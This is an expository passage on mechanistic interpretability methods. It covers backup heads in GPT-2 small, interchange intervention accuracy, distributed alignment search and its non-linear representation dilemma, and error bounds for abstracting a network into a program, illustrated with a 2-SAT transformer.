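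Language models contain components whose effects depend on whether other components are working. The best-studied case is a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers help write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone.

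In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads across the whole range of pretraining text and found that later parts of several models compensated, though imperfectly and noisily. The effect is therefore not specific to one task.

Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components can miss a backup entirely. They construct a model that contains a dormant backup and an irrelevant component. In the intact model, the two have the same activations and derivatives, and removing either one has no effect. Any score based on these quantities must therefore be the same for both. Once the primary component is gone, removing the backup changes the output, but removing the irrelevant component doesn't.

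Gong and colleagues' method measures each candidate's effect twice, with the primary components present and with them removed, and ranks candidates by the increase. This takes two runs per candidate over the evaluation data, plus two shared runs, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. On the name task, the method separates the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score dropped to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The user must still supply the primary set, and a different choice may expose different backups.

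What makes the backups act is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. They set these core neurons to a series of values and measured how much other neurons, or similar small units, contributed to the verdict. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal activation, λ = −1 is the activation on the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. For each unit they fitted

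E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the unit's contribution and γ is a fixed coefficient.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses followed roughly straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 units that the core neurons can reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Many of these units oppose the verdict in the intact model, and removing the core signal reduces this opposition. The lines also predicted held-out intermediate values, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. The evidence from the larger models comes from one task and one answer position, and the response levels off beyond λ = −1.

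A fixed coefficient would simplify the contract, because one formula could describe the response without specifying two modes of operation. But whether the response is switch-like or linear, the unit depends on the core neurons' output. A program that leaves out this dependence misdescribes the unit, however well it predicts the output of the intact model.

Some backups may not respond to a loss at all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four backup heads that most resemble name movers and found that three of them have nearly the same effect whether the name movers are present or absent, so these are better described as parallel copies. Another backup head does respond to the loss of the name movers, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31.

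*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after researchers removed the circuit that four models use to represent whether something is alive, they found no compact backup circuit of any strength in the remaining connections. But their search ranked connections by scores computed on the full model. Gong and colleagues proved that this kind of information can miss a dormant backup, and a closely related score reached only 0.581 at finding the backups in GPT-2 small. The result makes it less likely that the models contain a second circuit that is active all along, but it is weak evidence against dormant ones.

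#### When an interaction violates a contract

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much a head's effect depends on its bypass, by patching in both directions between a normal prompt and one altered to use different names. For one name mover, inserting its normal activation into the altered run raised the margin by 2.575, while inserting its altered activation into the normal run lowered it by only 0.294. The head and the prompts are the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the activations in the rest of the network.

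Groups of heads interact too. Patching all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 heads of the circuit. The other 118 heads raise the margin when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is patched.

An interaction violates the contract only if the program doesn't predict it. If the program multiplied S by z, for example, the effect of changing h would depend on z by design. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero whenever the effects of the component and its bypass add downstream. They found it to be essentially zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, since the compiler gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream. They conclude that in trained models, only a full combinatorial or recursive search can guarantee control over these interactions, and that such a search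 is infeasible at current model sizes.

### Activations outside the normal range

A swap can also create a state that no input would produce. Suppose the addition network only receives inputs in which z equals x. Then h = 0 never occurs with z = 9, because a sum of 0 requires x = 0 and therefore z = 0. A swap from (0,0,0) into (9,2,9) creates this combination, although each activation is ordinary by itself.

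Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates between activations makes it hard to avoid producing activations outside the network's natural range. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of √2r from the centre. They show that, with enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

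The composition theorem requires a box of this kind because its assumptions allow every combination of admissible activations, including combinations that may never occur naturally. A contract that supports interchange tests must therefore cover some combinations of activations that no input produces, even when some input produces each activation separately.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in three common methods, which shift activations by the average difference between two classes, rebuild them from a small number of learned features, or swap them along learned directions. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural variation would explain. They add that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their results, because some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix that maps the deviation to zero, nothing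 downstream changes.

Other divergences can give the right output for the wrong reason. In one constructed example, three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural members of class A score 0.25 or 0.5 through the first two units, and members of class B score 0. Grant and colleagues shift a class-B activation by the average difference between the classes, and its score rises to 0.5, as one would expect if the shift turned B into A. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive on all natural inputs. When they project the activation back into the region that natural class-A activations span, the effect disappears.

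In an extension of the example, the shifted activation changes the network's answer only in some contexts. The network still answers A when the context value is below 0.75, but answers C above 0.75, even though the context alone would not produce C at values below 1. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that finding all such changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

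Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on the claim. A contract covers only what enters and leaves a component. If B uses a normally silent unit to return the right answer on an admissible activation, it has met its contract, although anyone trying to explain how B works internally would be misled. A dormant change that alters B's answer within the admissible range violates the contract, because the guarantee must hold for every admissible context, including untested ones.

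A contract can't reasonably cover every activation. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15, and there is no reason to expect a trained component to behave sensibly on inputs so far from its training inputs. For interchange tests, the contract's assumption must cover at least every combination of activations that are reachable cell by cell. It should also cover any codes a replacement for A may write, if someone intends to replace A, and amplified values, if someone intends to steer the network by amplifying features. It is better to leave out all other activations and prove that no component writes them.

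Researchers can also try to keep interventions closer to the natural range. Grant and colleagues train the learned directions with an added term that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same program values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, applying this term weakly reduced the divergence between swapped and natural activations without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, the distance between them fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with or without the term. Although the two versions were equally good by IIA, the directions with less divergence did better when applied to a new set of classes. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

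### When output-level tests are enough

A defender of interchange tests can reply that nobody runs these components in isolation. If the network is frozen, B receives only what this A writes, so an offset that B removes is part of the network's own code for S. The broken third copy does no harm, and B's behaviour on h = −1 is irrelevant because h never takes that value. If all swaps succeed, the contracts one can then write are true and cover every activation the network will ever use. Proving more would take extra work without telling users of the network anything they need to know.

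That defence is sound for a network that nobody will change, on a domain small enough to test completely. Lamport's complaint about compositional proofs also applies in that case. On larger domains, researchers can test only a sample of the swaps, so any claim about the rest has a statistical error.

Few networks in use stay frozen, however. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, changes the weights of A and B by different amounts, so an offset that used to cancel may stop cancelling. Rounding the weights to save memory slightly changes every component. Even if the weights stay the same, new inputs can enlarge the set of reachable activations. If x may now be as large as 12, A can write sums up to 21, and no earlier swap tested B on anything above 18.

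Removing a component is also a replacement, and people may remove one because they learned from a test what it does. If someone disabled the three name movers in GPT-2 small to stop it from naming the recipient, about 89% of the margin would remain.

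## How much the map from activations to program values may do

The abstraction maps so far have been simple, such as multiplying by 10, but the definition of a contract doesn't require this. Suppose component A of the addition network copies x and y into two neurons, and the map for S adds the values of those neurons. On (4, 5, 6), A writes (4, 5) and the map returns 9. A meets its contract for all 100 pairs of digits, even though it only copies its inputs and the map does the addition.

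If B adds all three numbers it receives, B meets its contract too, and every swap succeeds. For example, putting (4, 5) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The composition theorem still applies, and the network returns x + y + z. But one can no longer tell from the contract what A does, because any component that keeps the 100 pairs distinct would meet the same guarantee under some map.

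B then does the whole computation, and someone has to verify it. In the chain of nine components that adds ten digits, suppose the first eight only pass digits along, and each map adds up the digits so far. All eight contracts still hold, but the last component, which would otherwise need 820 checks, now needs ten billion, one for each possible input to the whole chain.

### Distributed alignment search

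When a cell is a group of neurons, the abstraction map has no effect on IIA, because the experimenter copies the cell's contents without decoding them. But networks often spread one variable over many neurons and use one neuron for several variables. Researchers therefore change the coordinates of a layer, swap some of the new coordinates and change back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this change an alignment map. It must be invertible, and after a swap the network continues from whatever activation the inverse returns, so the alignment map can affect IIA.

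*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses rotations as alignment maps. Its example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first layer rotates the input by 20°, and the network outputs true if the two activations add up to more than 1.8. Its output is correct for all four inputs. But with base (0,1) and source (1,1), copying the first neuron's activation from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs false where the program outputs true. Undoing the rotation first makes the first coordinate exactly p. Swapping that coordinate and rotating again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs true.

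Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network, so Geiger and colleagues learn it with a method called distributed alignment search. The analyst chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each program variable gets. The method then runs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the program's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights stay fixed.

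Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 100% on two tasks. In the first, a network judges whether (w = x) = (y = z), and it matches a program that computes the two inner equalities first. In the second, a language model judges whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word. It matches a program with one true-or-false variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the language model's subspace for this variable into one part for each word. They call it a "data structure" that holds the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. The model had carried the two words forward, much as the copying A carries x and y. They could not split the equality network's subspaces this way. Because IIA was perfect in both cases, they needed a separate analysis to find this difference.

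A rotation can even perform the addition in the opening example. If A writes (x, y), the coordinate along the diagonal of that plane is (x + y)/√2. Swapping this coordinate gives an IIA of 100%, and multiplying it by √2 decodes S. No linear map can compute the product of two digits from the same activation, so how well the restriction keeps the map from doing the computation itself depends on the program.

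### Subspaces that open another route

A learned subspace can also pass the test for the wrong reason. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping a subspace may change the output by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the analyst has in mind. Makelov's group called such results interpretability illusions.

The addition network can be built to produce an illusion. A writes S to a neuron u that B does not read, and a second neuron w is 0 on every input. B receives the digits by another route and returns x + y + z + 2w, so neither u nor w affects the answer in ordinary runs. For base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), the activations (u, w) are (3, 0) and (9, 0). Swapping only the diagonal coordinate of the plane of u and w moves the base to (6, 3), and B returns 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, which matches the program's output under the corresponding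 swap of S. The outputs match for every pair, so IIA is 100%. Swapping both neurons completely leaves the output unchanged and gives an IIA of 6.7%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method rather than from a basic flaw in it, and that they depend on how one defines causality. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.) The example gives some support to the second point. B responds to the diagonal coordinate if everything else stays the same, but in ordinary runs the other coordinate of the plane changes with it and cancels the effect.

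A contract allows B to depend only on its declared inputs, so applying it here doesn't require a settled definition of causality. The program has no variable for the other coordinate, so swapping only that coordinate should leave the output at 6. Instead, the swap changes the neurons to (6, −3) and B returns 0, which violates the contract. An analyst can detect this violation by swapping the leftover coordinates as well as the chosen ones.

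### Aligning a network with any program

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that every program for a task then matches every network that solves the task, for all interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer discards information.
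3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it without a tie.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each program variable one neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
5. The network answers correctly on every input.

The second assumption is the most substantive. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1, and they found no collisions in the small networks they tested. The tidy addition network violates it because A writes 0.9 for both 4 + 5 and 5 + 4, so no map could align that layer with a program that still needs x. Discarding information therefore limits which programs fit a network. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

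The proof starts with a layer that still encodes all three digits. The network may have computed in any order, perhaps adding y and z first. The alignment map gives each of the 1,000 activations new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the input, which is possible because any countable set of points fits on a line without overlaps. One coordinate becomes the cell for S, and a lookup table maps its codes to values of S, so the code for (4,5,6) maps to 9.

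In an ordinary run, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual correct answer. After a swap, the cell for S holds the code for (4,5,6) while the other coordinates hold codes for (1,2,3). No input produces this mixture, so whoever constructs the map is free to choose which activation the inverse returns for it. They look up S = 9 and z = 3, add them, and choose an activation from which the rest of the network outputs 12, which the third assumption guarantees exists. Because networks are continuous, nearby activations also produce 12, which leaves enough unused activations for every mixture. The addition network has 999,000 mixtures to assign. For programs with variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and the spare neurons carry the values of earlier variables.

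The map has performed both of the program's additions, one when it decodes the cell and one when it converts the mixture back. The same construction would also work for a program that adds y and z first. But the proof only shows that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting because it requires complete information about the network and its activations. They do not claim that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

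#### Experiments with trained and random networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are, the next is linear, and the most complex are reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

They first repeated the equality task with a three-layer network that was more than 99% accurate. Linear maps gave a much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier ones, which one might take as evidence about where the network computes the equalities. With non-linear maps the difference vanished, and IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. Even when the network had random weights and had learned nothing, the most complex map achieved over 80%. One program resisted. It copies the first argument and does everything else in a single step, and its IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect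 that their maps lacked the capacity for it, since the first argument seems to be present in the activations. (The inputs in this task are continuous, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.)

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task of naming who receives a gift. The program's one intermediate variable records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave it to B" or "A and B … B gave it to A". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but non-linear maps aligned the program with models of all sizes. IIA was perfect for every model with random weights, and somewhat lower for the two small models after training. The largest model begins to solve the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A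 linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

A model that can't do the task violates the fifth assumption, so these results go further than the theorem. They are the clearest evidence that the map can supply what the network lacks. The maps worked on new sentences, so they had not just memorised the training examples. But IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on a separate set.

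Sutter and colleagues call the choice of which maps to allow the non-linear representation dilemma. Analysts who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing from finding one that works. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers faced the same problem with probes and proposed limits on memorisation, plots of accuracy against complexity, and scores based on the length of the probe's description, but did not settle on any of them.

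### x and 1/x

Ambiguity has sources other than alignment maps, as Scheurer and colleagues' network that stores 1/x in place of x shows. Suppose the program later multiplies x by y, while the network divides y by 1/x. If an experimenter copies 1/4 into a run, the network computes 4y, as the program does when x is 4, so IIA is perfect. Scheurer and colleagues used the example to criticise causal scrubbing, a test that replaces an activation with one from a random input that the program treats as equivalent. Two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the replacement changes nothing, and the wrong description, that the network stores x, gets a perfect score here too.

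IIA uses only the program's output after a swap, so *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) omits the rest of the program. The user lists the possible answers and gives a rule for which of them a swap should produce, and the method learns a subspace from the frozen model's own answers. On a standard benchmark, it performs about as well as the usual supervised method with the same data and training budget. The method is convenient for locating a variable, but a contract must also specify the variable's value.

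Palumbo and colleagues separate x from 1/x by comparing decoded values directly and requiring the decoding map to be linear. For x = 1, 2 and 4, the network stores 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The straight line that decodes the first two correctly is 3 − 2h, where h is the stored value, but it returns 2.5 for the third instead of 4. Both requirements are needed, because without the comparison the analyst never uses the decoding map, and without linearity the analyst can pass by choosing 1/h as the map. Palumbo and colleagues note that this choice puts meaningful computation into the map, and that an analyst who prefers to keep complexity in the program would choose the correct description anyway.

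In a contract, however, 1/x may be a good way to encode x. If A is guaranteed to write 1/x and B is guaranteed to accept it, the components are compatible. A rule that requires linear decoding would reject this contract even though nothing is wrong with either component.

### Rules for a contract

One possible rule is that the analyst must fix the map before testing, which exposes compensating encodings. With a trained network, the analyst usually has to fit the map to some of the data and then freeze it, though one can also train a network towards a map chosen in advance. But the analyst can fix a map that adds the two numbers as easily as one that multiplies by 10, and with the adding map, an A that only copies the two numbers will pass.

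The composition theorem already requires the same map on both sides of an interface. This gives some protection against a map that does too much of the computation, because B has to produce the right output from whatever A writes. If A leaves the addition undone, B must do it. The protection holds only if the map is used to compare values and never to run the network. It does not apply to Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, because their inverse supplies the activation that B receives, so the map can do B's work as well as A's.

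Tests on held-out data catch maps that memorise, as the experiment with separate names showed. In the addition network, one could fit the map on some digit pairs and test it on the rest. Holding out whole sums is stricter, because a lookup table cannot predict sums it was not fitted to, while a straight line fitted to two sums predicts the other 17. This is probably too strict, because a network that uses 19 arbitrary codes for the sums would fail even if both of its components handled the codes perfectly. But a map that has learned to add will pass any held-out test, whatever A does.

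The remaining option is to limit the map's complexity, usually by requiring it to be linear. Muratore and Mathis do this partly because of Sutter and colleagues' result and partly because it lets them compare the size of an edit with that of a natural swap. Linearity also suits the architecture, since neurons take weighted sums and the next component can therefore read a linear direction in one step.

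There are also good reasons not to privilege linear maps. Networks compute non-linear functions, so nothing guarantees that they store every variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. They were tempted to favour linear maps because the maps' scores followed the language model's accuracy, but admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

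Distinguishing where a value is stored from how it is decoded resolves part of the disagreement. A circle representing the days of the week lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so an experimenter can find the plane with a rotation and swap it whole. Decoding the day from a point on the circle is not linear, but a seven-row table is enough to do it. The contract can therefore require cells to be linear subspaces without requiring linear decoding.

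The contract can admit only one activation for each program value, so that the table can't do the computation the component is supposed to do. If D(S) contains 19 activations, one for each sum, A has to write the same activation for (4, 5) as for (5, 4), (3, 6) and every other pair that adds up to 9. If the cell consists of the two neurons to which A copies its inputs, A violates this rule because it writes different activations, (4, 5) and (5, 4), for the same sum. Under the rule, the map can only label each of the 19 activations with its sum. The rule still allows 1/x and the seven points on the circle.

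If the analyst may also choose the cell by rotation, they can still do linear parts of the computation through their choice of coordinates, as with the diagonal of x and y, but not non-linear parts. For multiplication, no single linear coordinate of (x, y) takes the same value for all pairs of digits with the same product and different values for different products. A component that passes with a one-coordinate cell must therefore have done part of the multiplication itself.

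In some codes, no choice of linear cells can separate the variables. Sutter and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks that stored sequences in a fundamentally non-linear way. If two variables share the same directions and only a non-linear function can separate them, the analyst must either treat both as one larger interface, which makes the next component harder to verify, or accept a non-linear alignment map and justify its complexity.

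## From interchange accuracy to the error of the whole program

An interchange test of the chosen cells and maps usually gives a score below 100% on a trained network. The composition theorem doesn't apply at a score of 97%, because its premises have to hold for every admissible activation.

Because IIA is an average, it can be high even when the program always fails on some inputs. Suppose A in the addition network adds correctly except when x and y are both 9, where it writes the code for 17. One source in 100 has two nines, so IIA is 99% when the base and source are drawn uniformly. (A base with two nines doesn't lower IIA, because the swap overwrites h.) But someone who only adds 9, 9 and a third digit gets a wrong answer every time.

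Researchers also have to sample pairs of base and source inputs. The chain of nine components that adds ten digits has ten billion inputs, so each of its interfaces allows 10^20 ordered pairs, too many to run. Even running every pair would miss admissible activations that no input produces.

Finally, each score covers only one interface. If swapping only the running total before the last addition gives a perfect result, the activation there works as the sum of the first nine digits, and the last component adds to it correctly. The first eight components could still have added their digits in any order.

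### Scores on language models

On a narrow task, IIA in a language model can approach 100%, as it did when Sutter and colleagues fitted linear maps to a fully trained Pythia model. Such scores are hard to compare across papers because researchers choose their own tasks and swaps. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark in which the tasks, models and swaps are fixed. In one of its two tracks, on causal variables, participants submit a location in the network and a change of coordinates for the activation there, and the benchmark runs interchange tests on the coordinates they choose.

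The benchmark's tasks are naming who receives a gift, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, did no better than the original neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. Given Sutter and colleagues' results with random networks, it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the map. The benchmark offers some protection because its hidden test set for the gift task uses names and objects absent from the public data.

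Mueller and colleagues fix the sources for each base so that all methods are tested on the same pairs. This makes the scores comparable, but they cover only the chosen ones among the roughly 5.6 billion ordered pairs that about 75,000 arithmetic questions could form. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of source largely defines the task. For instance, if the source replaces a name with a random one, the model only has to rank the right name above a random name, which is easier than producing it.

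A program that always adds correctly does not exactly describe any of the four models, even before anyone swaps anything. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the best of them at addition, gets 96% of the sums right, so the program is wrong about it on at least 4% of these questions. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters gets 65% right.

### Component error and prefix error

Approximate abstraction replaces "for every input" with "for most inputs". Palumbo and colleagues do this separately for each step of a chain. Let a_i be the activation after component i on a random input, and p_i the value after i steps of the program on the same input. Let f_i be step i of the program, and let τ_i and γ_i be the abstraction and concretization maps for the activation after component i. Each of their four main axioms requires a condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for every i:

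- Prefix equivalence: τ_i(a_i) = p_i.
- Component equivalence: τ_i(a_i) = f_i(τ_{i−1}(a_{i−1})).
- Prefix replaceability: the network's output stays the same when γ_i(p_i) replaces a_i.
- Component replaceability: the network's output stays the same when γ_i(f_i(τ_{i−1}(a_{i−1}))) replaces a_i.

The prefix error is the probability that the first condition fails, and the component error is the probability that the second fails. Suppose the first component of the ten-digit chain writes 8 for 3 + 4, and the second adds 2 to get 10. The second component made no error, because it received 8. But the program has 9 at that point, so the prefix is wrong.

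Component equivalence has the same equation as a contract's guarantee, but it covers only the activations that this network produces on this distribution of inputs. If someone replaces the first component, the second receives different activations, so its component error has to be measured again.

Prefix error can grow from step to step, and Palumbo and colleagues derive a limit on how fast. Suppose that on some input the prefix is right after step i and component i + 1 makes no error. Then

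τ_{i+1}(a_{i+1}) = f_{i+1}(τ_i(a_i)) = f_{i+1}(p_i) = p_{i+1},

so the prefix is right after step i + 1 as well. It can be wrong there only if it was already wrong or the new component made an error, so each step adds at most ε to the probability of failure. At the first step the two kinds of error are the same. After i steps, therefore,

probability that the prefix agrees ≥ 1 − iε.

If each component's errors are independent of whether the prefix before it was right, the probabilities multiply and the bound improves to (1 − ε)^i.

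For 12 components with a component error of 0.01, the first formula guarantees agreement on 88% of inputs and the second on 88.6%. With a component error of 0.05, the guarantees fall to 40% and 54%. At that error rate, the first formula guarantees nothing for a chain of 20 components. To guarantee 99% agreement for 12 components, each component error must be no more than about 0.0008.

Agreement can fall to the lower figure of 40% if each of the 12 components fails on a separate 5% of inputs and no later component corrects the error. If the components mostly fail on the same few inputs, agreement will be much higher. Independent failures would give a figure between these two, so an analyst who assumes independence without evidence may overstate the guarantee.

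The argument also connects component errors to IIA. Suppose an experimenter swaps the activation after component j in a chain of n. The inserted activation decodes correctly unless the prefix was wrong in the source run, which happens with probability at most jε. After that, each remaining component can add its own error. If ε′ is the largest component error measured in runs with such swaps, then

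IIA at interface j ≥ 1 − jε − (n − j)ε′.

The experimenter has to measure ε′ separately because a swap combines activations that may never occur together in an ordinary run. We can't reverse the inequality to infer small component errors from a high IIA. The addition network with compensating offsets had an IIA of 100%, although both components failed on every input under the agreed map.

### Why replacement tests need stronger assumptions

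Even this weak bound does not hold for the two replaceability axioms without further assumptions. Consider a network that passes a number unchanged through two components and then reports whether it is at least 10. An analyst's program wrongly adds 1 at each of the first two steps. On an input of 8, replacing either component with its program step gives 9, and the network still reports "no". Replacing both gives 10, and the network reports "yes". If every input is 8, component replaceability has no error at either step, but prefix replaceability fails every time at the second step.

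The output didn't change after a single replacement because the last component gives the same answer for 8 and 9. Palumbo and colleagues recover the bound by assuming that every component is invertible, so that different activations always lead to different outputs, and that each concretization map reverses its abstraction map. An unchanged output then implies an unchanged activation, so the earlier argument applies.

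Few useful networks satisfy these assumptions. A component that adds two digits gives 9 for both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, so nobody can recover the digits from its output. A network that answers yes or no about thousands of inputs can't be invertible as a whole. The condition on the maps also requires a single activation for each program value, whereas trained networks usually produce slightly different activations for the same value. So an analyst who wants to know what happens when the program replaces several components at once has to test that case directly.

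### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues tested all four axioms on a small transformer trained to solve 2-SAT, a standard problem in logic. Each input is a formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. A clause joins two variables or their negations with "or", as in "x0 or not x1". The model has to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. The transformer has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second, and it answered 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

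From the attention patterns and the behaviour of individual neurons, they arrived at a program with three steps:

1. Parse the text into a list of ten clauses.
2. Evaluate the formula under various assignments, and write 34 true-or-false values.
3. Return "satisfiable" if any of the 34 values is true.

The first layer parses the formula. The 34 values correspond to hidden neurons in the second layer, the only ones of its 512 that noticeably affect the answer. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, few enough for a network of this size to try them all. However, the neurons don't match the assignments one-to-one. Some respond to several assignments, and some become less active when the formula is also true under a particular other assignment. Palumbo and colleagues described each neuron with a small decision tree, which can express such exceptions, and also with a simpler rule that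 the neuron is active if any assignment from a list makes the formula true.

They then repeated the tests on a deliberately damaged version of the program, in which the parsing step replaces each clause with a random one 1% of the time. The table gives the errors with decision trees, first for the original program and then for the damaged one. Each entry is a 95% upper confidence limit, so the observed failure rates are slightly lower.

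| Axiom | Parse | Evaluate | Combine with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 / 0.0955 | 0.182 / 0.212 | 0.0128 / 0.0315 |
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 / 0.0942 | 0.182 / 0.182 | 0.00433 / 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 / 0.0583 | 0.0128 / 0.0312 | 0.0128 / 0.0318 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 / 0.0581 | 0.0128 / 0.0128 | 0.00433 / 0.00433 |

A formula has ten clauses, so the damage affects about 9.6% of formulas, and the errors for the parsing step rise to roughly that level. The component errors of the later steps don't change, because their tests start from the network's own activations, which a fault in the program's parser can't affect. Prefix error at the final step rises from 0.0128 to 0.0315, because the prefix test runs the program from the start, on its own faulty clauses. Someone who tested only the last two components would have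 missed the fault. Since Palumbo and colleagues put the errors into the program, the experiment shows that prefix tests detect a wrong description, but it doesn't measure how faults inside the network spread.

#### Why the worst case is so far off

The three component errors of the original program add up to a worst-case prefix error of about 0.186. The measured error is 0.0128, about one-fifteenth of that. Almost all of the sum comes from the evaluation step, where the program and the network disagree on up to 18.2% of formulas. But that step compares the whole list of 34 values, so a disagreement about a single neuron counts as a failure.

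The final "or" discards most of these disagreements. Suppose neurons 3 and 7 are active on a satisfiable formula, but the program predicts 3 and 9. Both lists contain a true value, so both lead to "satisfiable". An error changes the answer only if it turns an all-false list into one with a true value, or the reverse. A final step that counted the true values would have preserved many more of the errors.

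The simpler rules for the neurons predict the final answer better than the decision trees do, even though they are less accurate at the interface. They mispredict the list on up to 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the trees, but their final prefix error is only 0.0029. The simpler rules are therefore better for forecasting the network's answers. The trees are better as a contract for the evaluation step, which might be needed if another component will read the 34 values individually, although an error of 18% is too large for most purposes.

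#### Exact decoding without exact replacement

The parsing step decodes perfectly on the test formulas, but replacing it changes the model's answer in about 4% of cases. The replacement writes one standard activation for each clause and average activations everywhere else. The real first layer writes activations that vary with the rest of the formula, and the second layer evidently responds to some of that variation. Even a flawless parser would therefore change the same share of answers if it wrote the standard activations. In contract terms, the second layer's assumption about its input doesn't safely include these activations, even though they decode to the right clauses.

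Replacing the first two components together does less damage, about 1.3%, provided the inserted activations for "true" are well above the map's threshold for true.

The perfect decoding also depends on Palumbo and colleagues treating "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause. If the order must match, the error rises to 0.849. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer.

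A similar choice is harder to defend in their other case study, a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Its intermediate values are continuous, so exact equality almost never holds. For the second component, Palumbo and colleagues count two values as equal if exchanging them changes neither the network's nor the program's later behaviour, and they find a perfect match. When they round the values to one decimal place, the error is 1, the highest possible. They acknowledge that the looser comparison limits what the equivalence axioms can show about the network's internals. Because that comparison depends only on later effects, it is close to being another test of the output.

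### What a clean sample proves

The smallest number in the table, 0.0000374, is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate when no test failed. Palumbo and colleagues set aside 40% of 200,000 formulas for testing, or 80,000, and the decoded clauses matched on every one. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of no failures in 80,000 independent tests would be (1 − ε)^80,000, which falls to 5% when ε is about 0.0000374. For any large number of tests n without a failure, the limit is close to 3/n. When some tests fail, Palumbo and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which derives limits from the same binomial probabilities.

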